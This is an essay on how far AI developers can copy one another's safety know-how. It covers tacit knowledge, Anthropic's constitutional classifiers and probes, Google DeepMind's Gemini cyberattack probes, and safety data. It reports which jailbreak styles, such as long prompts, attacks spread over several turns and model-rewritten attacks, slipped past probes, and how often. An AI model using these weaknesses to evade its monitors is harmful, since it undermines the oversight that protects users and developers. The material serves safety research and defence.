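# Safety know-how that AI developers cannot easily copy from one another

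## Know-how that publication does not pass on

Safety know-how is a developer's knowledge of how to keep an AI system from doing harm. This includes how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, how to catch the ones it fails to refuse, and how to find its faults before users do. Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish part of this knowledge in research papers. The rest stays inside each company, in its data, tools and test results and in what its staff know. How much competitors can reproduce from the papers alone affects how safe their systems are and whether safety research is profitable for the company that funds it.

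In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that transmitting information often costs very little, so a single buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. A company that expects this will spend less on research than the research is worth to everyone. Economists call a benefit that others receive without paying a *spillover*, and the degree to which an investor in research keeps the gains from it *appropriability*. *Position* (2025), which argues for making leading developers release small "analog" versions of their models, applies Arrow's argument to AI safety research. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar point about data: if certain training data makes models safer, each developer has a reason to let the others collect it. Safety research also has large upfront fixed costs, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that these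 costs and the spillovers together probably leave exploratory safety work undersupplied. Trout infers this from theory and does not measure a shortfall. The article recommends an insurance mandate, and Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

All of this assumes that a rival can easily use published safety research. One objection is that much of what makes a deployed system safe cannot be copied from a paper. Judging that objection requires some knowledge of what developers do to a model before they release it.

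### How developers train and guard a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer first adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a recipe for a poison.

A second round of training shapes how the model answers people. The developer collects examples of good replies, including refusals, and trains the model to imitate them. People or other models then compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and the model sometimes fails to refuse when it should. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers look for jailbreaks by *red-teaming*,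 in which testers try to make the system misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them, so many developers add a *safety classifier*, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags harmful ones. It learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. It usually produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks. A threshold that is too high lets harmful requests through, while one that is too low causes *false refusals*, such as blocking a nurse who asks about an overdose. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes less compute and reads the guarded model's *activations*, the internal numerical states the model computes while it processes text.

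### Three ways know-how stays behind

A paper can describe every step above and still leave a reader unable to get the same result.

*Tacit* know-how is skill and judgement that people use but cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced red-teamer can sense from a hesitant, half-complete refusal that rephrasing the request once more will get past it, but may not be able to state a rule for telling this.

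*Data-bound* know-how depends on data that other developers do not have. For example, a developer can choose the score at which a classifier blocks by testing the classifier on *production traffic*, which is what real users send to the deployed system and what it answers. A paper can describe this procedure in a paragraph, but the right score depends on who the developer's users are, such as how many of them are nurses.

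*Model-specific* know-how works only with the model it was fitted to. A probe, for example, is a list of weights, one for each activation it reads. In a model that was trained differently, activations in the same positions hold different information, so a rival who obtained the probe would still have to fit a new one.

### Sticky or withheld

Some safety knowledge stays with its developer because it is *sticky*, meaning that it would be hard to transfer even if the developer wanted to share it. Other safety knowledge is *withheld*, meaning that the developer could easily write it down and pass it on but keeps it quiet. The two look alike to outsiders.

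An unpublished list of rules on what a model may say about explosives is merely withheld, since the developer could email it in a minute. Knowing how to apply the list is harder to share. A rule that allows general education but forbids practical instruction requires rulings on many borderline requests, and the people who made those rulings may not have recorded their reasons.

A labelled dataset is harder to classify. Experts may have spent months on it, and a rival without it would have to pay for that work again. But copying the file costs almost nothing, and the test concerns the cost of transfer rather than production, so the dataset also counts as withheld. Some stickiness can remain, because the labels follow one company's policy and a recipient with a different policy would have to relabel part of the set.

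A tester's judgement is hard to transfer. Even a developer eager to share it could do little more than lend the tester to another developer for a few months and hope that the staff there learn.

A rival who has only the published paper lacks both the knowledge a developer withheld and the skills that disclosure can't teach, so the distinction hardly matters at first. It matters later because a policy change, leak, theft or new law can quickly release withheld knowledge, but none of these would teach anyone to red-team.

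### Polanyi, Collins and von Hippel

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*. His first example was a cyclist who keeps her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. He argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to the whole they form, and loses the whole when she focuses on the cues, as when a batsman watches his bat and misses the ball. Polanyi applied the same idea to recognition. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. He also drew on experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when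 questioned they could not correctly name the syllables that preceded them.

Red-teaming resembles diagnosis more than cycling. Polanyi granted that analysis can reveal some of a skill's hidden particulars, as motion studies do for manual skills, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. So a developer could probably write down part of what its best testers do. Polanyi's essay does not settle the empirical question of how much.

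In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", had one running early in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later the North American groups from which the technique had come.

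Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged people with a group that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve links he mapped involved a longer stay or a move. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

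Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and other scientists described answering visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. But the source laboratories failed to pass on much of it because they did not know which details mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance stopped the laser from working. Those who had visited a working laboratory built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Ignorance at the source could also make a task look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very fine machining.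 A recipient found the job impossible, but another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

Collins chose a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he did not claim that his laser builders were typical. He allowed that someone might yet build the laser from published instructions alone. He also noted that an American group was trying to follow a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but even that group began by telephoning the authors.

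In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given seeker can use. Tacit information is one kind of sticky information. Information can also be sticky because there is so much of it, or because the recipient lacks *absorptive capacity*, the ability to use outside knowledge, which a firm builds by doing its own research. Von Hippel's definition is wider than the test above because it includes any price that the holder chooses to charge. It therefore covers a trade secret with a high licence fee, which the test would class as merely withheld.

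The best evidence von Hippel cites does meet the narrower standard. The economist David Teece studied 26 international technology transfers in which both sides cooperated fully. He measured the cost of passing on methods and procedures, excluding what the machines and blueprints already contained. This cost averaged 19 percent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent. Passing on know-how therefore costs money even when its holder is willing, but the amount is hard to predict for any particular case. Von Hippel also describes how seed companies and experiment stations developed hybrid corn separately for each locality, because soil, rainfall and growing season differed. AI developers face much the same problem with a probe that they must refit for each model.

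### What changes with software

One British group told Collins that it had made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work. Software avoids this problem because a copied program is identical to the original, and a recipient can run it without understanding why its makers chose each setting. A developer that releases its code, data and weights therefore passes on much of the tacit knowledge that went into them. A paper passes on much less, so the comparison with Collins's physicists holds best for developers who have only the paper.

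Know-how missing from a paper is easier to recover when the work is software. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reconstructs working code from machine-learning papers. Its design draws on Collins's later classification of tacit knowledge. The agents study code from related papers, run their own attempt, read the errors and scores, and revise. They also use conventions gathered from many earlier reproductions. On 40 recent papers, the rebuilt programs performed on average within 10.04 percent of the official ones, compared with a gap of about 35 percent for the best earlier method. Without the step of running and revising, the gap rose to roughly 50 percent, so easy trial and error supplied much of what a physicist in 1971 had to get from a visit.

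The result applies only partly to safety. The 40 papers concern recommendation systems, time series and graph learning, and the agents had data to run on, public code from related work, and the original scores as targets. A rival rebuilding a safety classifier often has no access to the training examples or to the model it guarded. Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge as whatever their agents can recover once they have enough outside material, which excludes anything that cannot be recovered that way. The experiment does show that unwritten coding details do little to prevent copying, and they are likely to do less as agents improve. Know-how tied to particular data or models is more likely to remain hard to copy, as is human judgement where a program cannot score the outcome.

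### The transfer rate and the five carriers

The *transfer rate* is the share of one developer's safety gain that a rival also obtains, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new safeguard cuts successful jailbreaks from 20 per thousand attempts to 4, and that a rival who also started at 20 reads the paper and gets down to 12. The developer has gained 16 and the rival 8, so the transfer rate is 0.5. The rate means little unless we also know how much the rival spent, since a company that repeated all the work from scratch might reach 4 as well.

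A low transfer rate does not guarantee high appropriability either, because the gain can go to parties who are not rivals. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the company that supplies a language model may underinvest in safety because the businesses that build products on it do not pay for the investment's full value. Companies may also have too little reason to pay for protecting potential victims who are outsiders, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, whether or not anyone can copy the method.

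Five carriers hold most of what a published method leaves out:

- safety classifiers and probes fitted to one model
- safety training data and records of real use
- findings from red-teaming
- internal tools and operating routines
- experienced staff

In each case, it matters what a rival with only the paper would have to redo, and how much money and time that would take. The money goes to computing or expert labellers. The work can also take time that money cannot always shorten. For example, a company with few users cannot buy a year of its own production traffic.

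## Safety classifiers and probes fitted to one model

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind each published a detailed account of how they build classifiers and probes to guard their models. Both accounts are based on work on real products, so a rival that reads them learns which designs work with ordinary users, though it still has to build and fit its own classifiers and probes.

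### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system extends a design from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

Developers start with a list of written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Some rules name forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and others name permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. The developers give the rules to a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and it writes questions and answers about both kinds of topic. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then translate and reword the examples to add variety. The rule behind each example determines whether it counts as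 harmful, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

The developers use these examples to turn a small language model into a classifier. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer. Testers later found attacks that got past both, because neither classifier read the request and the answer together. The newer *exchange classifier* reads both and updates its score as the model writes the answer. Running it on all traffic cost about 50 percent more than the two older classifiers.

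To reduce computation, Anthropic added a probe that runs first. The probe reads activations that the guarded model already computes, so it adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's Gemma models. A probe on a large Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per *token*, the word or fragment of a word that a model processes at each step. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

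At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Language models compute in successive layers, and this probe takes activations from all of them. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

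A single odd token could push the total up and block a harmless answer, so the researchers averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In deployment, a running average serves the same purpose and requires storing only one number.

Choosing the weights is harder because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, before the rest of the answer exists. Many harmful exchanges open just like harmless ones. If training counted errors at all tokens equally, it would push the scores for these shared openings towards 0.5, even though the openings are harmless.

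The researchers solved this by changing the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Their loss gives exponentially more weight to tokens where the averaged total is high. At the setting they used, a token with a total of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a total of −3. A low score on the opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, provided that the score rises later, while one confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a great deal. This suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off the answer.

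When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two totals, each taken before σ turns it into a probability:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and if the system blocks only scores above 0, the answer goes through. The second classifier can therefore clear an exchange that the probe flagged, and it usually does. Anthropic ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

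### Four versions compared

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions of the system. It counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table shows compute use on a scale where the earlier design is 100.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand red-teaming queries | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
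|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe first | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to measure, but the evidence for a gain in robustness comes from very few cases. If the oldest and newest versions were equally easy to break, the newest, which received 22 percent of their combined queries, would still account for at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about one time in seven by chance. The three newer versions had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest version's rate. This is better evidence that reading the request and the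 answer together helps, but it provides little information about whether the probe adds further protection.

Anthropic also changed the conditions between tests, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers sample questions with the marking scheme. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier to find, so the count may understate how good the newest system is. But the reward programme missed some attacks. Expert testers working outside it used *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, to break the version with two exchange classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

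The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the earlier design, but Cunningham and colleagues also quote 0.38 percent for it. The two figures describe different systems. The 0.38 percent comes from a 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues, who tested classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. These classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chat service. The 0.073 percent comes from a later rebuild of the same design, with different classifiers and with rules for all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic set the rebuild's thresholds to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and then measured the 0.073 percent in the first week after deployment.

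The choice of baseline affects how large the improvement looks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. Against a baseline of 0.073 percent, the drop is about a third. Compared with the version that used two exchange classifiers, refusals went up. The summary also reports that the added compute is roughly 1 percent of what the guarded model uses, down from 23.7 percent in 2025.

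### What a rival would have to supply

A competent engineer could draw the whole system from the 2026 paper. The table below sets out what the engineer would still lack.

| Part | What Anthropic has published | What a rival must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The chemical-weapons version, in 2025 | Rules for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Training examples | How to generate and filter them | The examples themselves |
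| Probe | Formula, loss, averaging window and choice of layers | Weights fitted to its own model |
| Second classifier | The model that Anthropic started from | A small model of its own, and the training |
| Final score | The weights 0.55 and 0.45 | Thresholds for escalating and blocking |
| Attack tests | Rewards, method of marking and results | Testers, questions and the resulting exchanges |
| Checks on real use | Rates of escalation and refusal | Its own traffic |

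Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons rules in full. The list of permitted topics may be more useful to a rival than the list of forbidden ones. It includes topics that share words with forbidden ones, such as purifying natural gas and getting into a college laboratory. Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40 percent, because the classifier learned to tell permitted topics from forbidden ones. The 2026 system uses broader rules, which Cunningham and colleagues do not publish. A rival could use the chemical list as a template but would need specialists to write the rest.

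The 2025 paper also lists tips that a copyist would probably miss. Collins's laser builders often failed because the source laboratory did not know which details mattered, whereas Sharma and colleagues tried to list them. Their tips include removing stray refusals from the generated examples and continuing to update the rules as tests reveal weaknesses. They admit that they did not test every tip in a controlled experiment. In a separate experiment, they found that classifiers worked best when they started from a model with no training in how to answer people, probably because that training already shapes what a model treats as harmful.

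Some of the advice takes judgement to apply. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks, and training on them improved their first system. They left such data out of the chemical-weapons system because the supposedly harmless examples that came with it were too close to the forbidden topics. A rival would have to examine its own examples to decide whether to include such data.

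Cunningham and colleagues do not publish the training exchanges or the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges that they used to compare probes. They report that the probe needed about a quarter of the training set, but do not give the set's size. Most of this information is withheld rather than hard to transfer. Sharma and colleagues said they omitted certain details of the 2025 design for security reasons, and publishing a full set of successful attacks would be dangerous.

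Other gaps hinder a rival less than they appear to. The paper does not name the internal model that served as a low-compute first classifier, but the probe replaced that model in the production system. Anthropic does not state the threshold for escalation, but a rival could choose whichever threshold escalates about 5.5 percent of its own traffic. The blocking thresholds also depend less on private data than one might expect. For earlier versions, Anthropic set them using WildChat, which anyone can download, and then checked the result on production traffic.

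The weights in the final score are easy to copy, but they may not suit a new system. If a rival's classifier produced totals twice as large as Anthropic's, the same weight of 0.45 would give it twice the influence. Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights worked almost as well in their tests, so a rival could start with those and adjust them.

The architecture is the part that spreads most easily. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already used a lightweight topic filter to decide which conversations a more compute-intensive classifier should read. But a rival who copied the architecture would not get the whole saving in compute. Moving from one exchange classifier to two cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated second classifier accounted for a factor of 3, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute partly to engineering improvements that they do not describe. If the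 gains simply multiply, a rival without that factor of 3 would end up at about 10 on the table's scale instead of 3.5, which is still only about a tenth of the compute that the earlier design used.

Testing is probably the largest expense. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first reward programme, and testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. The production system then underwent another 1,736 hours of testing. A rival can reuse Anthropic's method for running and marking such tests, but the results apply to Anthropic's system, so the rival would have to attack its own.

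### What Google DeepMind's failed probes can save a rival

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report their failures in more detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

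The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Cybersecurity specialists had collected and labelled the short attacks. The test sets were larger and deliberately different, and included very long prompts, known jailbreaks and *hard negatives*, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which left 436 of 2,147.

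To set each probe's threshold, the researchers had to decide how many missed attacks a false alarm was worth. They used a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each e is the error rate on one dataset. The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised the weighted average of these error rates on one collection of data, then compared the probes on another.

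The weight of 50 reflects how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would stop about 100 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. A rival can easily copy the formula, but a company that sells mainly to security firms would care much more about hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble attacks) and might prefer a different probe.

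The simplest probe averaged its score over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of long ones, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average of a long text. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.88 percent of the long attacks. The probe the researchers selected averaged its score over windows of ten tokens, kept the highest average, and missed 3.03 percent of the long attacks.

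One probe variant caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14 percent of long harmless prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.23 percent of those prompts, and its weighted error was 2.64 percent, compared with 6.18 percent for the simple average.

A rival who reads these results can skip several designs that would have failed. Kramár and colleagues compared 13 variants and trained their probes from 100 random starting points each. These runs take little compute, however, so a rival gains more from learning that the problem exists. On short attacks, the simple probe looked only somewhat worse than the selected one, which missed 8.58 percent. A developer who tested only short prompts could have deployed the simple probe without noticing that it was useless on long ones. A rival can also skip the obvious remedy of training on long prompts, which worked about as well as the selected probe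 but cost 22 times as much.

The study also shows that one company's published method can perform poorly when another company tries it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed that a probe should keep a running average of its scores and report the highest value. Kramár and colleagues tried this on Gemini with the same setting. The probe missed only 1.73 percent of long attacks, but it flagged 75.41 percent of harmless conversations about security, and its weighted error of 8.63 percent was higher than that of the simple average. The comparison may be unfair to Anthropic's method, because Google DeepMind tested it on a different model and a different kind of misuse, using a training set-up that suited larger probes. But a company that adopts a rival's published method faces the same kinds of mismatch.

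Even the selected probe missed 26.25 percent of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten to escape detection. Error was lowest when the probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8 percent of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The uncertainty around that error estimate is wide, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic settled on much the same arrangement.

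### Why a probe works with only one model

The probe in Anthropic's system is specific to the model it guards. The second classifier depends less on that model because it reads text, so a copy could guard another company's chatbot once someone had reset the threshold. Anthropic itself used a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. Rivals lack the second classifier only because Anthropic withholds it.

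Suppose model A has only two activations, which are (2, 0) for harmful text and (0, 2) for harmless text. A probe with weights (1, −1) and no constant term scores the harmful text 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2 and the harmless text 1 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

Model B was trained differently. It may distinguish the two texts just as well, but it represents the difference in another way. It produces (0, 2) for the harmful text and (−2, 0) for the harmless one. The probe's old weights give 0 − 2 = −2 for the harmful text and −2 − 0 = −2 for the harmless one. The probe therefore classifies both texts as harmless, and no threshold can separate them because their scores are equal.

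A developer can fix this by running the same two texts through model B and fitting new weights. The weights (1, 1) give 0 + 2 = 2 for the harmful text and −2 + 0 = −2 for the harmless one. Developers can reuse the same labelled examples to fit separate weights for each model, because whether a text is harmful doesn't depend on which model processes it.

Work at both companies is consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 but used activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. They describe training such probes as extremely efficient, and they tried several variants at once. Kramár and colleagues retrained their designs on Gemma 2, a smaller model whose weights Google has released, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news.

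Their results on Gemma 2 also show that a design can lose its advantage on another model. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. The design that had solved the long-prompt problem scored about 0.979, and the attention probe, which had missed most long attacks on Gemini, scored slightly higher at 0.983. In this test, the examples resembled the training examples, so there was no long-prompt problem to solve. A rival therefore has to know what its own users will send before it can pick a design from the paper.

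A probe can also be reused without labels, by translating model B's activations into model A's. In the example, the translation rule is to swap the two numbers and then change the sign of the second. This turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) and (−2, 0) into (0, 2), so the old weights work again. Applying the rule and then the weights (1, −1) is the same as applying the weights (1, 1) directly, and those are the weights that retraining produced.

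The same rule, applied in reverse, would convert a *steering direction* from one model to the other. A steering direction is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding (−2, 2) turns the harmful pattern into the harmless one in model A, and adding (−2, −2) does the same in model B.

A developer can work out such a rule by running many texts through both models and comparing the activations. If this worked well between real models, labelled data would matter less than the example suggests. One obstacle is the size of the rule. A full translation rule between two layers of 4,096 activations each has nearly 17 million numbers, while a probe on one of those layers has 4,096 weights. Two real models may also differ in ways that no simple rule captures. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues tests a translated probe, and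 a company that already has labelled examples has little reason to try, since refitting the probe is easier.

A rival without labelled examples would benefit more, but it would need the original probe and the activations of the model that the probe was fitted to. Anthropic publishes neither for Claude, and a customer who sends Claude a text gets only text back, so the rival has to produce its own labelled examples.

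## Safety training data and records of real use

To train a safeguard or check that it works, a rival needs data as well as a design. Developers use four kinds of data: examples that teach a model to refuse, borderline cases that experts have labelled, synthetic examples that a model writes from a set of rules, and records of how people use the product. A rival can download, buy or generate most of this, but it can collect its own records of real use only once it has users.

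### Four kinds of safety data

Models learn to refuse from requests paired with good replies, and from judgements about which replies are better or safer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe to train the model that scored the safety of its R1 system, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). Labelling that many prompts by hand at one a minute would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year for one person.

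Much of this material is free. Between 2022 and 2024, companies and universities released large collections of harmful prompts, jailbreaks and preference judgements, and newer projects use them. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, takes all its prompts from public collections, including XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Borderline cases take more skill to choose and label. Cybersecurity specialists working with Kramár and colleagues chose and labelled harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probe that Google DeepMind selected flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts but 6.71 percent of these requests. Without these examples, a developer would not have known that its probe was almost ten times as likely to flag a legitimate security question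 as an ordinary prompt. Any company can hire specialists to do the same work under its own policy.

Synthetic data, such as the exchanges behind Anthropic's classifiers, needs less expert time because the labels come from the rules. Google DeepMind used synthetic data for situations that people would find tedious to write. It generated conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, as well as similar ones that stay innocent. It also attached whole code repositories to short requests, which produced harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

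Production traffic is a by-product of running a service. Developers can add abuse records to it, such as exchanges that a safeguard flagged and notes on accounts that staff investigated. They pay to store the data, remove personal information and have people review samples. Google DeepMind used random chat and coding traffic, with personal information removed, to measure how often its probes raised false alarms.

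### Why real use is the hardest to replace

A developer can invent harmless requests to test a classifier, but it will miss the ones nobody thinks of. For example, beekeepers treat hives for mites by vaporising oxalic acid. Someone writing test questions about chemical weapons is unlikely to think of this, but if a chatbot has millions of users, some of them will be beekeepers. If the classifier blocks their questions, the developer can find those conversations and correct the mistake.

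People who write rules against misuse have to guess what attackers will try. A company with abuse records can compare those guesses with what people did, and may find that it spent months defending against an elaborate jailbreak that hardly anyone uses. But the records contain only detected misuse, and people whose requests fail may move to another product.

Public collections of chats can partly replace a developer's own records of use. Anthropic set the thresholds of two of its systems so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on production traffic, the older design refused 0.073 percent and the exchange classifier 0.038 percent. WildChat therefore gave roughly the right level, but a rival with only WildChat would have thought the two systems equally disruptive, when one refused nearly twice as often as the other. The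 systems guarded different models, so part of the difference may come from their users, which WildChat also cannot capture.

Data from a different product may not help much either. *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of x.ai, a company whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google, despite holding so many emails and calendars, had no relevant data, because none of those emails showed a person negotiating with an agent. Likewise, a search company's logs show what people look up, but not how they respond when a chatbot refuses a request.

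### When more users stop helping

A company with more users collects more data, which it can use to improve its product and attract still more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between companies that learn this way. It distinguishes *within-user learning*, where a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, from *across-user learning*, where it also improves the product for others. Safety learning is mostly across-user. For example, when a developer stops its system from blocking one beekeeper, the change also helps other beekeepers, including future users.

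How much of a lead this gives depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. A smart thermostat learns its owner's preferences quickly, so Nest, which made the first one, soon faced strong competitors. By contrast, according to Hagiu and Wright, a moderate amount of driving data might bring a driver-assistance system to 90 percent accuracy, but 99.99 percent would take far more. Most of the value comes from that last gain in accuracy, because the remaining errors can kill people.

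Safety data for language models has both patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard wrongly blocks 1 conversation in 2,000, and that one kind of serious misuse occurs once in 10 million conversations. If an event happens at rate p, a developer with n conversations will see it about np times. The developer's estimate of the rate will typically have a relative error of about 1/√(np), and the chance of seeing the event at least once is about 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ.

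| Conversations | Wrongly blocked | Typical error in the estimated false-refusal rate | Chance that the rare misuse appears at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 500 | 4.5% | 10% |
| 30 million | 15,000 | 0.8% | 95% |

A company with a million conversations can measure its false refusals well enough for most purposes, and 29 million more would add little. But it would probably miss the rare misuse altogether. Beyond that size, more users help mainly with finding rare problems, and this benefit hardly slows until the company is very large.

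The best evidence that more training data eventually stops improving a real safeguard comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their training exchanges and found that adding more did not improve it. This suggests that a rival could manage with a much smaller dataset than Anthropic's. However, a probe is a very simple classifier, and a larger one might keep improving with more data. The exchanges were also synthetic, and a model that keeps writing from the same rules will eventually produce exchanges much like those it has already written. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of more real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

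Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that probes need diverse training data, as well as a suitable design, to work in new situations. They used separate validation data to choose among 100 versions of each design, and the version they chose often did much worse on the final test than the best of the 100. Some of that gap is luck, since the top score among 100 versions is partly due to chance. But the researchers think that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose better probes. Extra data may therefore be more useful for choosing between safeguards than for training them.

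Some data also goes out of date. A record of last year's jailbreaks loses value once developers have fixed the weaknesses they exploited, whereas a record of beekeepers' questions about mites stays useful because beekeepers will keep asking them. A newcomer therefore does not have to match everything an older company has collected. Hagiu and Wright add that a newcomer with a better algorithm may gain more from each new customer, and can afford to charge less to attract customers.

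In a companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that advantages from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as the advantage of joining the messaging service one's friends already use. They also warn that forcing leading companies to share data may hurt customers. One possible reason is that a company has less to gain from attracting users if it must pass on what it learns from them.

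### What self-driving car companies keep to themselves

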